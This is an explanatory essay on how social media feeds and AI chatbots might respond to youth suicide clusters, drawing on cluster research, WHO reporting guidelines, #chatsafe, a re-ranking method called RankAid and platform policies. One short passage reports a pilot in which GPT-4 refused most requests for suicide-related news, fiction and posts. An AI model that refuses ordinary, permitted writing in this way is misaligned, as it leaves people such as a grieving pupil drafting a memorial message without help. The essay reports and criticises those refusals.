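# How AI Chatbots and Feeds Should Act During Suicide Clusters

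## What suicide clusters are, and how feeds and chatbots reach them

Anyone in distress or thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia. People in other countries can contact a national crisis line or the emergency services.

A suicide cluster is a group of suicides closer together in time, and often in place, than would be expected by chance or for that community. A point cluster occurs in one community or institution, such as a town, a school or a psychiatric ward. A mass cluster is a short rise in suicides across a large population, usually after a widely reported death. The current guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opens with *Background and Rationale* (Ballesteros, Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues, 2024), which describes clusters as rare but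 says they can leave a community with long grief and fear of further deaths. The paper adds that researchers have no standard test for whether a number of deaths is higher than expected.

Different tests for a suicide cluster pick out largely different deaths. *Understanding the characteristics and mechanisms underlying suicide clusters in Australian youth* (Hill, Too and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of finding clusters among 3,027 Australians aged 10 to 24 who died by suicide over ten years. Software that scans for places and times with more deaths than expected identified 69 of these people. Coroners' inquests into suspected clusters identified 40, and a search of police and coroners' reports for groups of at least three young people with social links identified 37. Only 12 of the 133 people identified by any method were identified by more than one, so two careful officials could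 have their facts right and still disagree about whether a town has a cluster.

Two suicides within a month at a school of 900 pupils could be due to chance, though they will not look that way to the people there. Robinson, Too and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial suicide clusters in Australia between 2010 and 2012*, counted about 7 suicides a year for every 100,000 young Australians. If every pupil had that risk and no death affected another, a school of this size would lose two pupils in the same calendar month about once in 6,000 years. In a country with 3,000 such schools, it would happen at one of them about every two years.

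Under England's official guidance, *Responding to suicide clusters* (2026), the school could get help without waiting for a statistician to confirm a cluster. In the guidance, a cluster usually means three or more linked deaths, but two are likely to be enough among young people and in schools, and officials who are unsure should still convene a response group. The CDC likewise advises communities to consider finding and referring people at high risk whether or not the number of deaths is statistically significant. The school would then receive postvention, which is organised support for a community after a suicide, meant to ease grief and prevent further deaths.

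### Why deaths might cluster

Contagion is the process by which exposure to one person's suicidal behaviour makes such behaviour more likely in another. The exposure may be direct, through knowing the person, or indirect, through news and posts about a stranger. The word has caused much confusion. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide Contagion*, reviewed 340 academic texts and found that a fifth of them used "contagion" simply to mean a cluster. That usage makes the argument circular, because the closeness of the deaths is taken as proof of the spread that is supposed to explain it.

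Clusters can also form without any spreading, through assortative relating, which is the tendency of people with similar risks to be friends or neighbours. *Risk factors associated with suicide clusters in Australian youth* (Hill, Spittal and colleagues, 2020) explains that this could happen when vulnerable young people who already know one another all experience the same stressful event. The two pupils at the invented school may have been friends because both were already struggling. The researchers found signs of both spreading and assortative relating in the Australian clusters. The two processes can operate together, since a suicide seldom has a single cause.

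What a technology company should do depends on how much each explains. If contagion explains much of a cluster, then what pupils see about the deaths matters a great deal. If assortative relating does, limiting posts about the deaths will achieve less, and getting help to the friends of those who died will achieve more. Researchers disagree about how large the contagion effect is.

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after media portrayals of suicide. It is named after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, because some of its readers in the 1770s died by suicide, apparently in imitation of its hero. The Papageno effect is the protective effect of stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis. It is named after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, whom three boys talk out of suicide. *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization's resource for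 media professionals, accepts both effects and encourages journalists to concentrate on the second kind of story. Much of the research on these effects concerned newspapers and television, where an editor makes a single decision about what the whole audience gets.

### How many suicides fall in clusters

Most estimates attribute a small share of teenage suicides to clusters. Ballesteros and colleagues give a figure of 1–2% for the United States. *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide* cites an American analysis that found an average of about 2% at ages 15 to 19, but as much as 13% in some states.

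Youth suicides are more likely than adult suicides to occur in clusters. Robinson and colleagues found that 5.6% of youth suicides in Australia occurred in clusters, compared with 2.3% of adult suicides. One proposed reason is that young people identify more readily with someone like themselves. In *Space–time self-harm and suicide clusters in two cities in Taiwan*, Lu, Conway and colleagues (2023) found clusters when they searched each age group separately but none when they pooled all ages, so a search that ignores age may miss some clusters.

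The estimated share of suicides that occur in clusters depends on method at least as much as on age. Robinson and colleagues looked for places with too many deaths over three years, without requiring the deaths to be close together in time. Hill, Too and colleagues did require this, and they found only 2.3% of youth suicides in clusters using the same national register. Lu and colleagues used exact addresses and dates and found 0.59% of suicides at all ages in clusters. They also examined why others had reported much higher shares. A figure of 13.5% for ten American states came from data already grouped into six-month blocks, which may have inflated it, and a figure of 17.7% for a rural area of Spain was based on only 96 deaths.

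Such a number can depend heavily on researchers' judgement, as it did in South Korea. In *An exploratory study on spatiotemporal clustering of suicide in Korean adolescents*, Choi, Roh and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to group deaths that were close together in space and time. It found 23 groups, one of which contained 395 of the 652 deaths and spanned nearly five years. That group reflected little more than the number of people living around Seoul, so the researchers excluded it and kept the 15 tightest groups, which contained 63 deaths, or 9.7% of the total. A different cut-off would have given a different percentage. Korea may have more clustering than Taiwan or Australia, but these studies cannot establish whether it does.

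A low single-digit percentage for young people, and less for adults, is a reasonable working figure, though it may be too low. Louis Appleby, who co-chairs the advisory group on England's suicide prevention strategy, writes in the foreword to *Responding to suicide clusters* that most specialists now believe clusters are more common than they had realised. The scans look for people who lived near one another, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not detect a cluster formed through an online social network, the kind a feed would be most likely to contribute to.

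### How a feed picks up a death

After a second death at a school, pupils and others in the community will use social media to share the news, create memorial pages, offer sympathy and sometimes blame people. Much of this does good. *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response* (La Sala, Pirkis and colleagues, 2023) describes social media as an important source of connection for grieving young people, but also as a place where many come across suicide-related material they weren't looking for.

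The mechanism that brings it to them is the recommender system, software that predicts what a user will engage with and orders a feed by that prediction. Say a pupil posts a video in memory of a friend. The software shows it to some classmates and records what each one does: how long they watch, whether they replay it, like it, comment or pass it on. From records like these it estimates, for every post it might show a given pupil next, how likely she is to do each of those things. It then combines the estimates into a score. A much simplified version would be

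score = chance of watching to the end + 2 × chance of liking + 4 × chance of sharing.

If the estimates for the memorial video are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, it scores 1.8. A football clip with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 scores 0.78. The memorial video goes on top. She watches it, the software adds that to her record, and the estimates for similar videos go up. (The numbers and weights here are invented; real systems use many more signals, and companies keep adjusting them.)

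That sum does not separate grief from enjoyment. A girl who plays the video four times because she cannot take it in produces much the same data as a girl replaying a song. These systems also estimate what one person will watch from what similar people have watched, so once half the year group is watching memorial videos, a pupil who has searched for nothing and liked nothing may find them in her feed. If people who watch memorial videos also tend to watch posts about despair, the software may offer her those posts next, although they have nothing to do with her school.

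Companies can re-rank a feed, which means changing the order of recommended items after the main system has scored them, for example to add variety or to push down posts that a safety filter has flagged. An editor at a local paper has no equivalent, because every reader gets the same paper. The audience is different too. In *A Pilot Case-Control Study of the Social Media Activity*, which compared Facebook posts after cluster and non-cluster suicides, Law, Too and colleagues (2021) point out that people on social media make content as well as consume it. At the invented school, most of the people posting about the death are teenagers who have just lost a friend.

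### How a chatbot enters the same events

A chatbot uses a language model to reply to what the user types, rather than ordering posts in a feed. Its training and the company's standing instructions shape its replies. It becomes involved in the events at the school when a user mentions them.

Some pupils will ask what happened. A chatbot that can search the web may then combine news stories, rumours and forum posts into one confident-sounding paragraph, which can include details that the local paper deliberately left out. Others will be mourning, and may want help with a message for the memorial page or ask whether they should have noticed something. A few will confide that they are thinking about suicide themselves. Clinicians call this suicidal ideation, a term that also covers planning suicide but not attempting it. One pupil may do all of this in a single evening, starting with a factual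 question.

Chatbot conversations are private, so nobody at school can respond to what a pupil types as a friend might respond to a worrying post, by calling her or telling a teacher. The chatbot usually has no information about which school she attends, or that forty of her schoolmates have asked about the same death since lunchtime. Only the company could look at these conversations together, and people disagree about whether it should.

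### One rule for a whole town

After a suicide, young people in a town may get advice from form tutors, parents, doctors, clergy and the editor of the local paper. The advice varies, and some of it is wrong. If a hundred pupils put the same question to a hundred different adults, and one adult in twenty gives a harmful answer, about five pupils will get harmful advice, and the others may well correct it. If all hundred instead ask the same chatbot, which answers that question by a single rule, and the rule has a one-in-twenty chance of being harmful, the average is still five. But the actual number will be either none or all hundred, and if the rule is harmful, no classmate will have received better advice from the chatbot.

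A company's rule, good or bad, applies to everyone in an affected town at once, even though chatbot replies are worded differently in each conversation and every pupil sees a different feed. After a celebrity's death, the same rule applies across a whole country in a single night. A company that discovers its rule is harmful can change it for everyone within hours, whereas no school could retrain a hundred adults that fast. But the company has to discover the harm first, and a rule that slightly raises the risk for millions of people may produce no single case that anyone would recognise as its result.

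### Four answers for the school

People who accept everything above still disagree about what a feed and a chatbot should do at the invented school.

One view is that feeds and chatbots should both follow media guidelines, which are expert advice on how to talk about suicide safely. The feed would favour stories of recovery over dramatic accounts of the deaths. The chatbot would leave out methods and locations, avoid giving a single cause, and tell users where to find help.

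Another view is that the company should move distressing posts down in the feeds of pupils whose activity suggests they are struggling, and have the chatbot answer those pupils with more care than it would a curious stranger.

A third view is that feeds and chatbots should not attempt mood interventions unless the pupils have agreed to them. A mood intervention is a deliberate change to what people see or are told in order to alter how they feel. Under this view, the feed would offer pupils a setting to see less about the deaths, and the chatbot would answer honestly and offer help openly.

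The fourth would let local responders lead. The feed would carry the messages that the school and health officials choose, and the chatbot would direct pupils to the people those officials name. Both would follow a crisis protocol, a plan agreed in advance that specifies who may start special measures, what they are and when they end.

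## The view that AI should follow the rules for reporting suicide

Newsrooms have had rules for covering suicide for decades, and the simplest answer for the school is to hold feeds and chatbots to the same rules. An editor decides which stories to run, how to word them and where to put them. Software now does some of this work when it ranks posts in a feed or words a chatbot's reply. If a description of how someone died can harm a vulnerable reader in a newspaper, it can also harm her in a chatbot's reply.

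The rules also require no information about the reader. A company that leaves methods out of every answer protects a pupil nobody has realized is at risk, without reading her messages or guessing at her state of mind. And because a company's rule applies to everyone in a town at once, there is some reason to prefer one that specialists have been revising for over twenty years.

The best-known version of these rules comes from WHO and the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which apply it to online and social media as well as to print and broadcasting. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler of the Medical University of Vienna and Daniel Reidenberg of the American charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education led the 2023 edition, and Jane Pirkis of the University of Melbourne led the 2008 edition. The American Association of Suicidology recommends the current text on its page *Media Reporting*.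 They all had mainly journalists in mind. WHO's annex on new media covers posts, links, comment sections and blogs, so applying the rules to a private conversation with a chatbot extends them beyond what WHO addressed.

### What the rules ask for

WHO gives journalists six things to do and eight to avoid. They should leave out the method, the site, the contents of any note, and photos or video of the scene. They should keep the word "suicide" out of headlines, avoid language that makes suicide look romantic, normal or like a solution, and not attribute a death to a single cause. They should not lead with the story or keep repeating it. They should tell readers where to find help, give accurate facts about suicide, report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts, and take special care when covering celebrity deaths or interviewing bereaved people. The list also covers journalists' own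 wellbeing.

The reasons behind the reporting rules matter when applying them to a new medium. If an article blames a suicide on a break-up, a reader going through a break-up may identify with the person who died. A long list of helplines can leave people unsure which to call, so WHO recommends naming only a few. It also warns against flooding a community with coverage of suicide, including educational and preventive coverage.

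A team at Orygen, a youth mental health centre in Melbourne, wrote guidelines called #chatsafe for teenagers posting about a friend, separate from the rules for journalists. *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, which had 173 items and a section on memorial pages. Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) wrote the current version, described in *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*. They began by searching the literature for possible advice, which they took from 149 academic articles and 52 other sources. They also held three roundtables with social media companies, two with Australian health officials and one with young people.

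The resulting questionnaire had 427 items. Two panels, one of 29 professionals and one of 74 young people, voted on each item, which went into the guidelines only if at least 80% of each panel approved it. Items that narrowly missed this threshold went to a second vote, along with new suggestions. The final 191 items fall under eight themes: general tips, creating content, consuming content, livestreams, games and hoaxes, online communities, bereavement, and advice for influencers.

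This procedure, the Delphi method, can show what informed people agree on where experiments are scarce, but it cannot show that the advice works. About 14 of the 74 young panellists had lost someone to suicide, which is few for guidelines on how to mourn, and 31 of the 74 did not complete the second round. The panels did not endorse two pieces of advice from 2018, asking someone directly whether they are suicidal and putting content warnings on posts. The team still added a passage explaining that asking is not unsafe, and made clear that the panels had not endorsed it.

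There is little evidence on how #chatsafe affects its readers. In *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?*, La Sala, Teh and colleagues (2021) sent young people #chatsafe posts for 12 weeks. Of the 514 who completed the first questionnaire, 189 finished the study. Those 189 felt more able to step in when someone online seemed suicidal, but the study had no control group. Robinson, La Sala and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention on Young People's Ability*, set out a randomised trial with 400 participants that would include one. The trial's main outcome is a questionnaire score for communicating safely, so even a good result would not show whether fewer people come to harm.

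### Whether guidelines save lives

The classic case is Vienna, where suicides on the underground railway rose from 1984, during a period of sensational newspaper coverage. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and began asking the press to play down its reports or drop them. According to the review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, 19 people died by suicide or attempted it on the network in the first half of 1987, and 3 in the second half. Suicides there stayed about 75% lower for five years. WHO reports that the city's overall suicide rate also fell by 20%.

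A drop that steep within months is hard to dismiss, but there was no comparison city, and the association acted at the top of a three-year rise, when some fall was likely anyway. The 20% citywide fall is even harder to attribute to the change in reporting on underground suicides, because most suicides in a large city happen elsewhere, and those deaths must account for most of the fall. The original study also found no significant link between clusters of suicides and press reports, which weakens Vienna as evidence about clusters. The review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other test of reporting guidelines at a single site.

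There is clearer evidence that reporting guidelines change what journalists write than that they reduce suicides. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries or regions in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (2026). After guidelines came out, the share of articles that left out the method rose by a third, and the share that avoided blaming a single cause rose by 16%. Journalists still led with suicide stories and repeated them about as much as before. Only three of the studies counted deaths, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a margin of error from a 16% fall to an 11% rise.

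Austria had the largest fall, especially in regions where the press worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. The two Canadian studies were less encouraging, and some Canadian journalists had opposed the guidelines. This pattern helps the advocates' case, because guidelines can hardly work where people ignore them, and a technology company can build them into its software without having to persuade journalists. But the Austrian regions where the press cooperated may have been improving for other reasons.

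The field is also small. Scotti Requena and colleagues, who include Niederkrotenthaler and Pirkis, acknowledge that they wrote several of the studies they pooled. Their results may still be right, but replication by outsiders would make them more convincing. The list of things to avoid has better support, though it is indirect. If suicides rise by an average of 13% after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide, as WHO reports from a 2020 pooled analysis, then avoiding such coverage should prevent some of the rise.

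### Stories of people who came through

The early WHO guidelines concentrated on preventing harm, and later editions put more weight on stories of recovery. The research behind that change began with a 2010 Austrian study by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues. According to WHO's summary, suicide rates fell in areas where reports about people who had overcome a crisis reached a large share of the population. This is called the Papageno effect. Because the study compared areas, it could not establish whether the people who read the reports were the ones who benefited.

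Eight randomised trials then tested materials such as videos and prevention websites about coping with suicidal thoughts. Their pooled results showed a small reduction in suicidal ideation among vulnerable people. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Austrian study, but the trials measured suicidal thoughts because they were too small to detect a difference in deaths.

The American rapper Logic used the phone number of the US suicide prevention lifeline as the title of a song. In a 2021 study, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared the 34 days when the song drew the most public attention with what earlier trends predicted. During those days, the lifeline received over 9,000 more calls than predicted, an increase of 6.9%, and 245 fewer people died by suicide than predicted, a decrease of 5.5%.

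Anything else that lowered suicides in those five weeks would make the song's effect look larger than it was. If the additional calls accounted for the whole fall, about one in 37 of them would have prevented a death, which seems too high. Perhaps the song also helped people who never called, or part of the fall was chance. Even a fraction of that effect would matter, given how easy it is to play a song.

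This gives the school a reason to include stories of recovery in pupils' feeds, but not to fill the feeds with them, given WHO's warning about flooding. WHO also advises against presenting one survivor as a hero, because recovery may then seem out of reach to someone in crisis. It recommends featuring several people with different experiences.

### Five rules in three products

Five of the rules carry most of the weight. Someone who wanted AI systems to keep them might translate them like this:

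| Rule | In a feed | In a news summary | In a private chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | Stop recommending posts that describe or show it | Leave it out, even where a source article prints it | Decline to give details, and explain why |
| No glorifying | Favour posts about the person's life over posts that present the death as an escape | Use plain words, and avoid "epidemic" | Help the user remember the person without treating the death as a solution |
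| No single cause | Stop recommending posts that blame one person or event | Give no simple reason, even one that a relative suggested | Explain that suicide has many causes, especially to someone who blames herself |
| Limited prominence | Limit how many posts about the death one user gets, and send no alerts | Do not open the day's summary with it | Do not bring up the death unprompted |
| Signpost help | Put one or two local services beside the posts | Name a service at the start | Offer a service, and keep talking |

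The rules are easy to apply to news summaries, and AI systems can already do most of this work. In *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025), two students and two language models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 40 Israeli newspaper articles against a WHO checklist. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students agreed with each other at 0.92. GPT-4 agreed with them at 0.81 and 0.87, and Claude Opus, which marked more strictly, at 0.73 and 0.78.

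Models can also rewrite articles to follow the guidelines more closely. In *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026) had an AI system rewrite 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French. Average compliance with WHO's guidelines rose from about 45% to about 85%, and a new group of human raters confirmed the improvement. If that holds up outside the study, a chatbot's summary of a death could be safer than the newspaper articles it draws on. However, the study didn't measure how the rewritten articles affected readers.

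Results have been different when a model writes from scratch. The conference abstract *Evaluating the Quality of Suicide-Related Narratives Generated by Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a pilot in which researchers asked GPT-4 for news reports, fiction and influencers' posts about suicide. It refused most of the requests. All 32 usable texts contained a message of hope, and 23 described alternatives to suicide, but 11 referred to an epidemic or a growing crisis, which WHO advises against. (The abstract lists 78 exclusions and 32 usable texts out of 100, so at least one number is wrong.) The refusals are more troubling, because a refusal breaks none of the eight prohibitions but gives no help to a pupil who wants to write something for a memorial page.

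### When the reader is a mourner

The rules for reporting suicide protect people who did not ask how someone died, whereas a chatbot usually answers someone who has asked. A newspaper shows the same article to all its readers, and most of them have no need to know how a stranger died, so they lose little when the article leaves out the method.

Suppose a girl at the school tells a chatbot that her friend died on Tuesday and asks whether it was because they had argued. The rule against naming a single cause helps here, because the chatbot can tell her that suicide has many causes and that no one argument explains it. Then she asks how he died. She may have heard conflicting rumours, and if the chatbot refuses to answer and gives her a phone number, she is left with those. But WHO counts people bereaved by suicide among those most vulnerable to imitation, so her grief is no reason to drop the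 rule against describing the method. A thoughtful adult would probably withhold the details and explain why, but would also ask what she had heard and how she was coping, and suggest talking to someone who knew the family, which rules about what to print don't cover.

Some of the advice can even hurt friends of the person who died. WHO strongly encourages journalists to present a celebrity's suicide as a preventable tragedy. That message is hopeful for the public, but it can sound like an accusation to a girl wondering whether she should have noticed something.

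Signposting also works differently in a conversation. A helpline number at the end of an article adds a source of help, but a chatbot that gives the number and stops there can cut the conversation short. In its own list of facts about suicide, WHO notes that talking openly can give a person time to reconsider.

In a feed, many small posts can together make a death too prominent. Suppose 250 pupils each post one tribute, and the software shows each tribute to 60 schoolmates. That makes 15,000 views, or nearly 17 for every pupil in a school of 900. There may be nothing wrong with any of the posts, yet for a day or two the death is the top story in the school. A rule about where to put a story cannot prevent this, because there is no single story to move. The company would have to limit how many of these posts each pupil sees. WHO gives no figure for such a limit, and research on newspapers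 can't easily supply one, because it compared papers and regions and did not count how many reports each reader saw.

The main objection to this view is that rules made for broadcasters silence mourners. WHO asks journalists to get the family's permission before using a picture of someone who was not widely known, advises news sites to switch off comments, and wants people discouraged from sharing stories of suicide. A boy who posts a photograph of his dead friend, leaves the comments open and writes that his friend is at peace now could break several rules at once. Following the rules would take away a way of grieving with the people who knew his friend, which Robinson and colleagues count among the benefits of social media, whereas an editor would give up some detail in a story. The #chatsafe team itself raised a version of this objection. La Sala and colleagues write that guidelines for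 the mainstream media do not necessarily transfer to social media and are unlikely to have much influence on young people.

Defenders of the rules can answer that #chatsafe exists for this reason, and that it advises young people on how to remember someone safely without telling them to keep quiet. They can add that a feed can leave the boy's post on his page and show it to his friends, but not recommend it to people who knew neither him nor the person who died. This would limit the post's reach without stopping his friends from mourning.

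That is a good answer for strangers, but a weaker one inside the school, because the software has only a partial record of who was close to whom. A girl who sat beside the dead boy for three years but never followed him online would look like a stranger in that record. A chatbot cannot take even this middle course. It has no page where the words can stay for people who want to read them, and if it will not talk about the death, the user has no one else in the conversation to talk to.

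## The view that feeds should be changed when people are at risk

Under the reporting rules, a company treats a girl whose best friend has just died much the same as a boy two years below her who never met the friend. Some people think the company should do more for the girl. If her activity suggests that she is struggling, they would have it move distressing posts down her feed for a few weeks and leave the boy's feed unchanged.

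### Why a company might step in

A feed has no neutral setting, because the company has already decided how much a share counts compared with a like. That decision can help put a memorial video for someone who died by suicide above a football clip. If the company leaves those weights alone after a second death, it is still choosing what users see.

Feeds' ranking weights favour posts that hold attention, and distressing posts can hold it very well. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), a paper on designing recommender systems together with their users, warns that ranking for engagement can expose vulnerable people to distressing material and lead children towards more extreme posts over time. Researchers disagree about how much harm feeds do, but a company doesn't need to wait for agreement before showing a grieving teenager fewer posts about despair.

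TikTok has already run two versions of its feed side by side. In December 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending many similar videos that could be harmful when watched repeatedly. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's reporting on a confidential company document about the test. According to the document, TikTok kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version to find out whether the safer feed reduced engagement, in a test that ran for up to a year. The test shows that TikTok is responsible for what its feed recommends, as Pixel Envy argues in the blog post *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*.

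The test proves that TikTok could choose between two feeds, but not that the newer one protected anybody. In a letter, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the company for the full results, including any effect on how much harmful material people saw (U.S. Senate, 2026). *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general has added the test to a lawsuit, and that TikTok denies such tests make the platform less safe for the people in them.

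The same document gives a reason to change the ranking as well as delete posts that break the rules. It describes a review of 7,563 videos that one teenager in the test saw in the two weeks before he died by suicide. Almost 10% broke TikTok's rules, while 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles and broke none. A list of videos cannot explain a death, but even perfect enforcement would have left that 73% in his feed, and most of those videos may have been harmless on their own.

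Suicide risk also rises and falls, so a temporary change to the feed might cover the worst weeks and then end. The harm from a mistake seems small, too. If the software wrongly flags a boy as vulnerable, he sees milder videos for two weeks, which is much less intrusive than a mistaken visit from the police.

### How RankAid re-orders a feed

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a re-ranking method called RankAid that would make this kind of change. It adjusts the recommender system's prediction for each item like this:

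score = max(0, relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value)

Relevance is the original prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vulnerability describes the user, from 0 for someone stable to 1 for someone in extreme crisis. RankAid does not estimate vulnerability, so another system has to, for instance by analysing what the user writes. Risk is how likely an item is to feed distress, and therapeutic value is how well it might comfort or distract someone. Both also range from 0 to 1. The company sets the weights α and β. A higher α lowers risky items more, and a higher β raises therapeutic ones more. The "max" stops a score from falling below zero.

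For a user with a vulnerability of 0, both adjustments vanish and the feed stays as it was. Suppose a tribute video has a relevance of 0.80, a risk of 0.70 and a therapeutic value of 0.30, and a comedy clip has 0.70, 0.05 and 0.85. (The relevance figures are invented. The others are the scores that the study's language model gave to a crime thriller and to *Toy Story*.) The tribute leads by 0.80 to 0.70. With α and β both at 0.2, the researchers' starting values, the scores at a vulnerability of 1 are

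tribute: 0.80 − 0.2 × 1 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.72

comedy clip: 0.70 − 0.2 × 1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.86

The two swap places at a vulnerability of about 0.42. The weights are small enough that a tribute with a relevance of 0.95 would still score 0.87 at a vulnerability of 1 and stay on top.

The item that RankAid moves down may be a memorial to the girl's best friend. The people who were closest to him are the most likely to post and search in ways that look like a crisis, so RankAid would push his memorial down furthest for them. A boy who barely knew him would still find it at the top. The company could reduce this problem by applying the formula only to posts from strangers. Even without that limit, the girl could still look for the memorial, but she might not realise that the software had moved it, and might think that everyone else had stopped posting about him.

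This scoring can also disadvantage stories of recovery, which WHO wants people to see. The language model is instructed to count hopelessness and self-harm towards an item's risk, and overcoming adversity towards its therapeutic value. A story about someone who came through a suicidal crisis contains all of these. If it scored 0.7 on both measures, the two adjustments would cancel out, and the comedy clip would rise above it. Raising β would lift the story, but would lift the comedy clip more. Software may also mislabel such stories, since *Recommending With, Not For* cites research in which recommender systems linked posts about recovering from an eating disorder with posts that promote one.

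RankAid also scores each item separately, so the fortieth tribute a user sees in an evening gets the same penalty as the first. If the danger is repetition, a limit on similar posts in a row addresses it more directly, and is closer to what TikTok was testing.

### What the simulation found

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings. They gave the language model Qwen 3.5 each film's title, genres and synopsis and told it to answer as a clinical psychologist. It labelled 18% of the 3,882 films harmful, 48% therapeutic and the rest neutral. The researchers then raised the simulated users' vulnerability step by step and recorded their top ten recommendations.

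| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

The researchers measured ranking accuracy with NDCG, a standard score that equals 1 if each list puts the user's highest-rated films at the top, in the right order. The score fell by about a third, which they call acceptable. They also note that their basic recommender was weak to begin with, so the relative fall matters more than the scores themselves.

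Much of that fall probably came from adding therapeutic films rather than removing harmful ones. Harmful films held about one place in ten at the start, while therapeutic films gained more than four, mostly from neutral films. A company that only wanted to reduce harm could set β to zero and change the feed less. In the earlier example, the comedy clip would then rank above the tribute only once vulnerability reached about 0.77. The researchers tried many combinations of weights and found that even small weights suppressed the harmful films.

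Losing a third of the accuracy may be acceptable for a list of films, but it is less so for a feed, where some of the posts people would no longer see come from friends.

The fall to zero shows only that the arithmetic works, because the same language model supplied both the risk scores that RankAid penalised and the labels that the researchers used to count harmful films. If the model misjudged what would upset someone in a crisis, the test could not detect the error. Nobody in the data was known to be in crisis, and the researchers assigned the vulnerability scores themselves, so the simulation did not test whether software could estimate them accurately. No human subjects took part, and the study did not measure whether a different list made anyone feel better.

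Pupils' feeds after a death at their school would also be harder to re-rank. Nearly half the films in the simulation were therapeutic, so there was always something cheerful to move up, whereas a bereaved pupil's feed might contain little except tributes. The simulation also counted only the first ten items, and a pupil who scrolls for two hours will get past those and reach the posts that RankAid moved down.

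Unlike real users, the simulated users also didn't react to the new recommendations. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chee and colleagues, which found that when people's preferences change in response to what they see, a fixed penalty on harmful items can fail or even increase harm in the long run. RankAid's penalty varies with the user's vulnerability, which may help, but the simulation didn't test whether it does.

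### Changing the feed without scoring the user

Some measures do not require guessing who is vulnerable. A company could rank posts about suicide lower for everyone in the area, which would also protect pupils who have shown no sign of distress. But this would affect thousands of adults who do not need it, and it might bury the school's notice about where to get help. It would also miss the dead boy's cousin in another city.

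Meta restricts feeds by users' age instead of their location. Davis, the company's head of safety, wrote in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* (2024) that Meta had begun to hide all posts about suicide and self-harm from teenagers, even when someone they follow shares them. In 2026 Meta announced that it would apply its default content limits for teenagers worldwide and extend them to Facebook's feed and short videos, Gizmodo reported. Such limits are in place before a death, so nobody has to notice a cluster first. But they can also hide a friend's tribute if the software treats it as a post about suicide. Davis reports that Meta acted on over 12 million pieces of suicide and self-harm content in three months of 2024, but this figure doesn't show whether teenagers were any safer.

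A company could also pause recommendations from strangers for a few weeks and keep showing friends' posts. Meta will soon have most of what it needs to do this. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states requires it to offer teenagers a non-personalised feed within four months of the agreement taking effect. PPC Land (2026) gives the effective date as 27 August, so the deadline falls in late December. PBS reports that teenagers will have to switch to the time-ordered feed themselves.

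The settlement also blocks teenagers' feeds overnight by default but leaves direct messages open (Rao, 2026, *Meta will pay $18 billion for teen safety*). That makes sense for a bereaved school, because a student who cannot sleep could still write to a friend.

Optional tools can have very little effect. When TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes, average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). A time-ordered feed could also show pupils more posts about the death. In the earlier example of 250 tributes in a school of 900, the software showed each pupil about 17, but a girl who follows 100 schoolmates would see about 28 in a feed of everything they post. Still, a pause would keep strangers' posts about despair out of her feed without hiding her friend's memorial,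 and for this school it looks like a better first step than RankAid.

A company that removes posts from a feed has to replace them. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) proposes using videos that the user has already watched and not reported. The company sets a limit on how often unwanted videos may appear, and the software calculates a cut-off score to keep within it. The software then replaces videos below the cut-off with old ones that the user watched for long enough. On data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, filtering repeats by watch time brought the chance of picking a harmful one close to zero. This test would work badly for grieving users, because the memorial video that the girl played four times would count as one of the safest to show her again.

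### Search panels and shared warnings

When someone searches for suicide or self-harm, a search panel offers help without changing the feed. Meta uses these panels, and Davis explains that the company directs people who search for or post such content to local organisations, including crisis lines in the United States. A panel responds to what the pupil has just typed, so the app does not need to keep estimating her state of mind. It also does not hide anything her friends have posted. But a panel cannot help someone who watches the feed and never searches. Davis gives no figures for how many people contact a service after seeing a panel, or how they fare.

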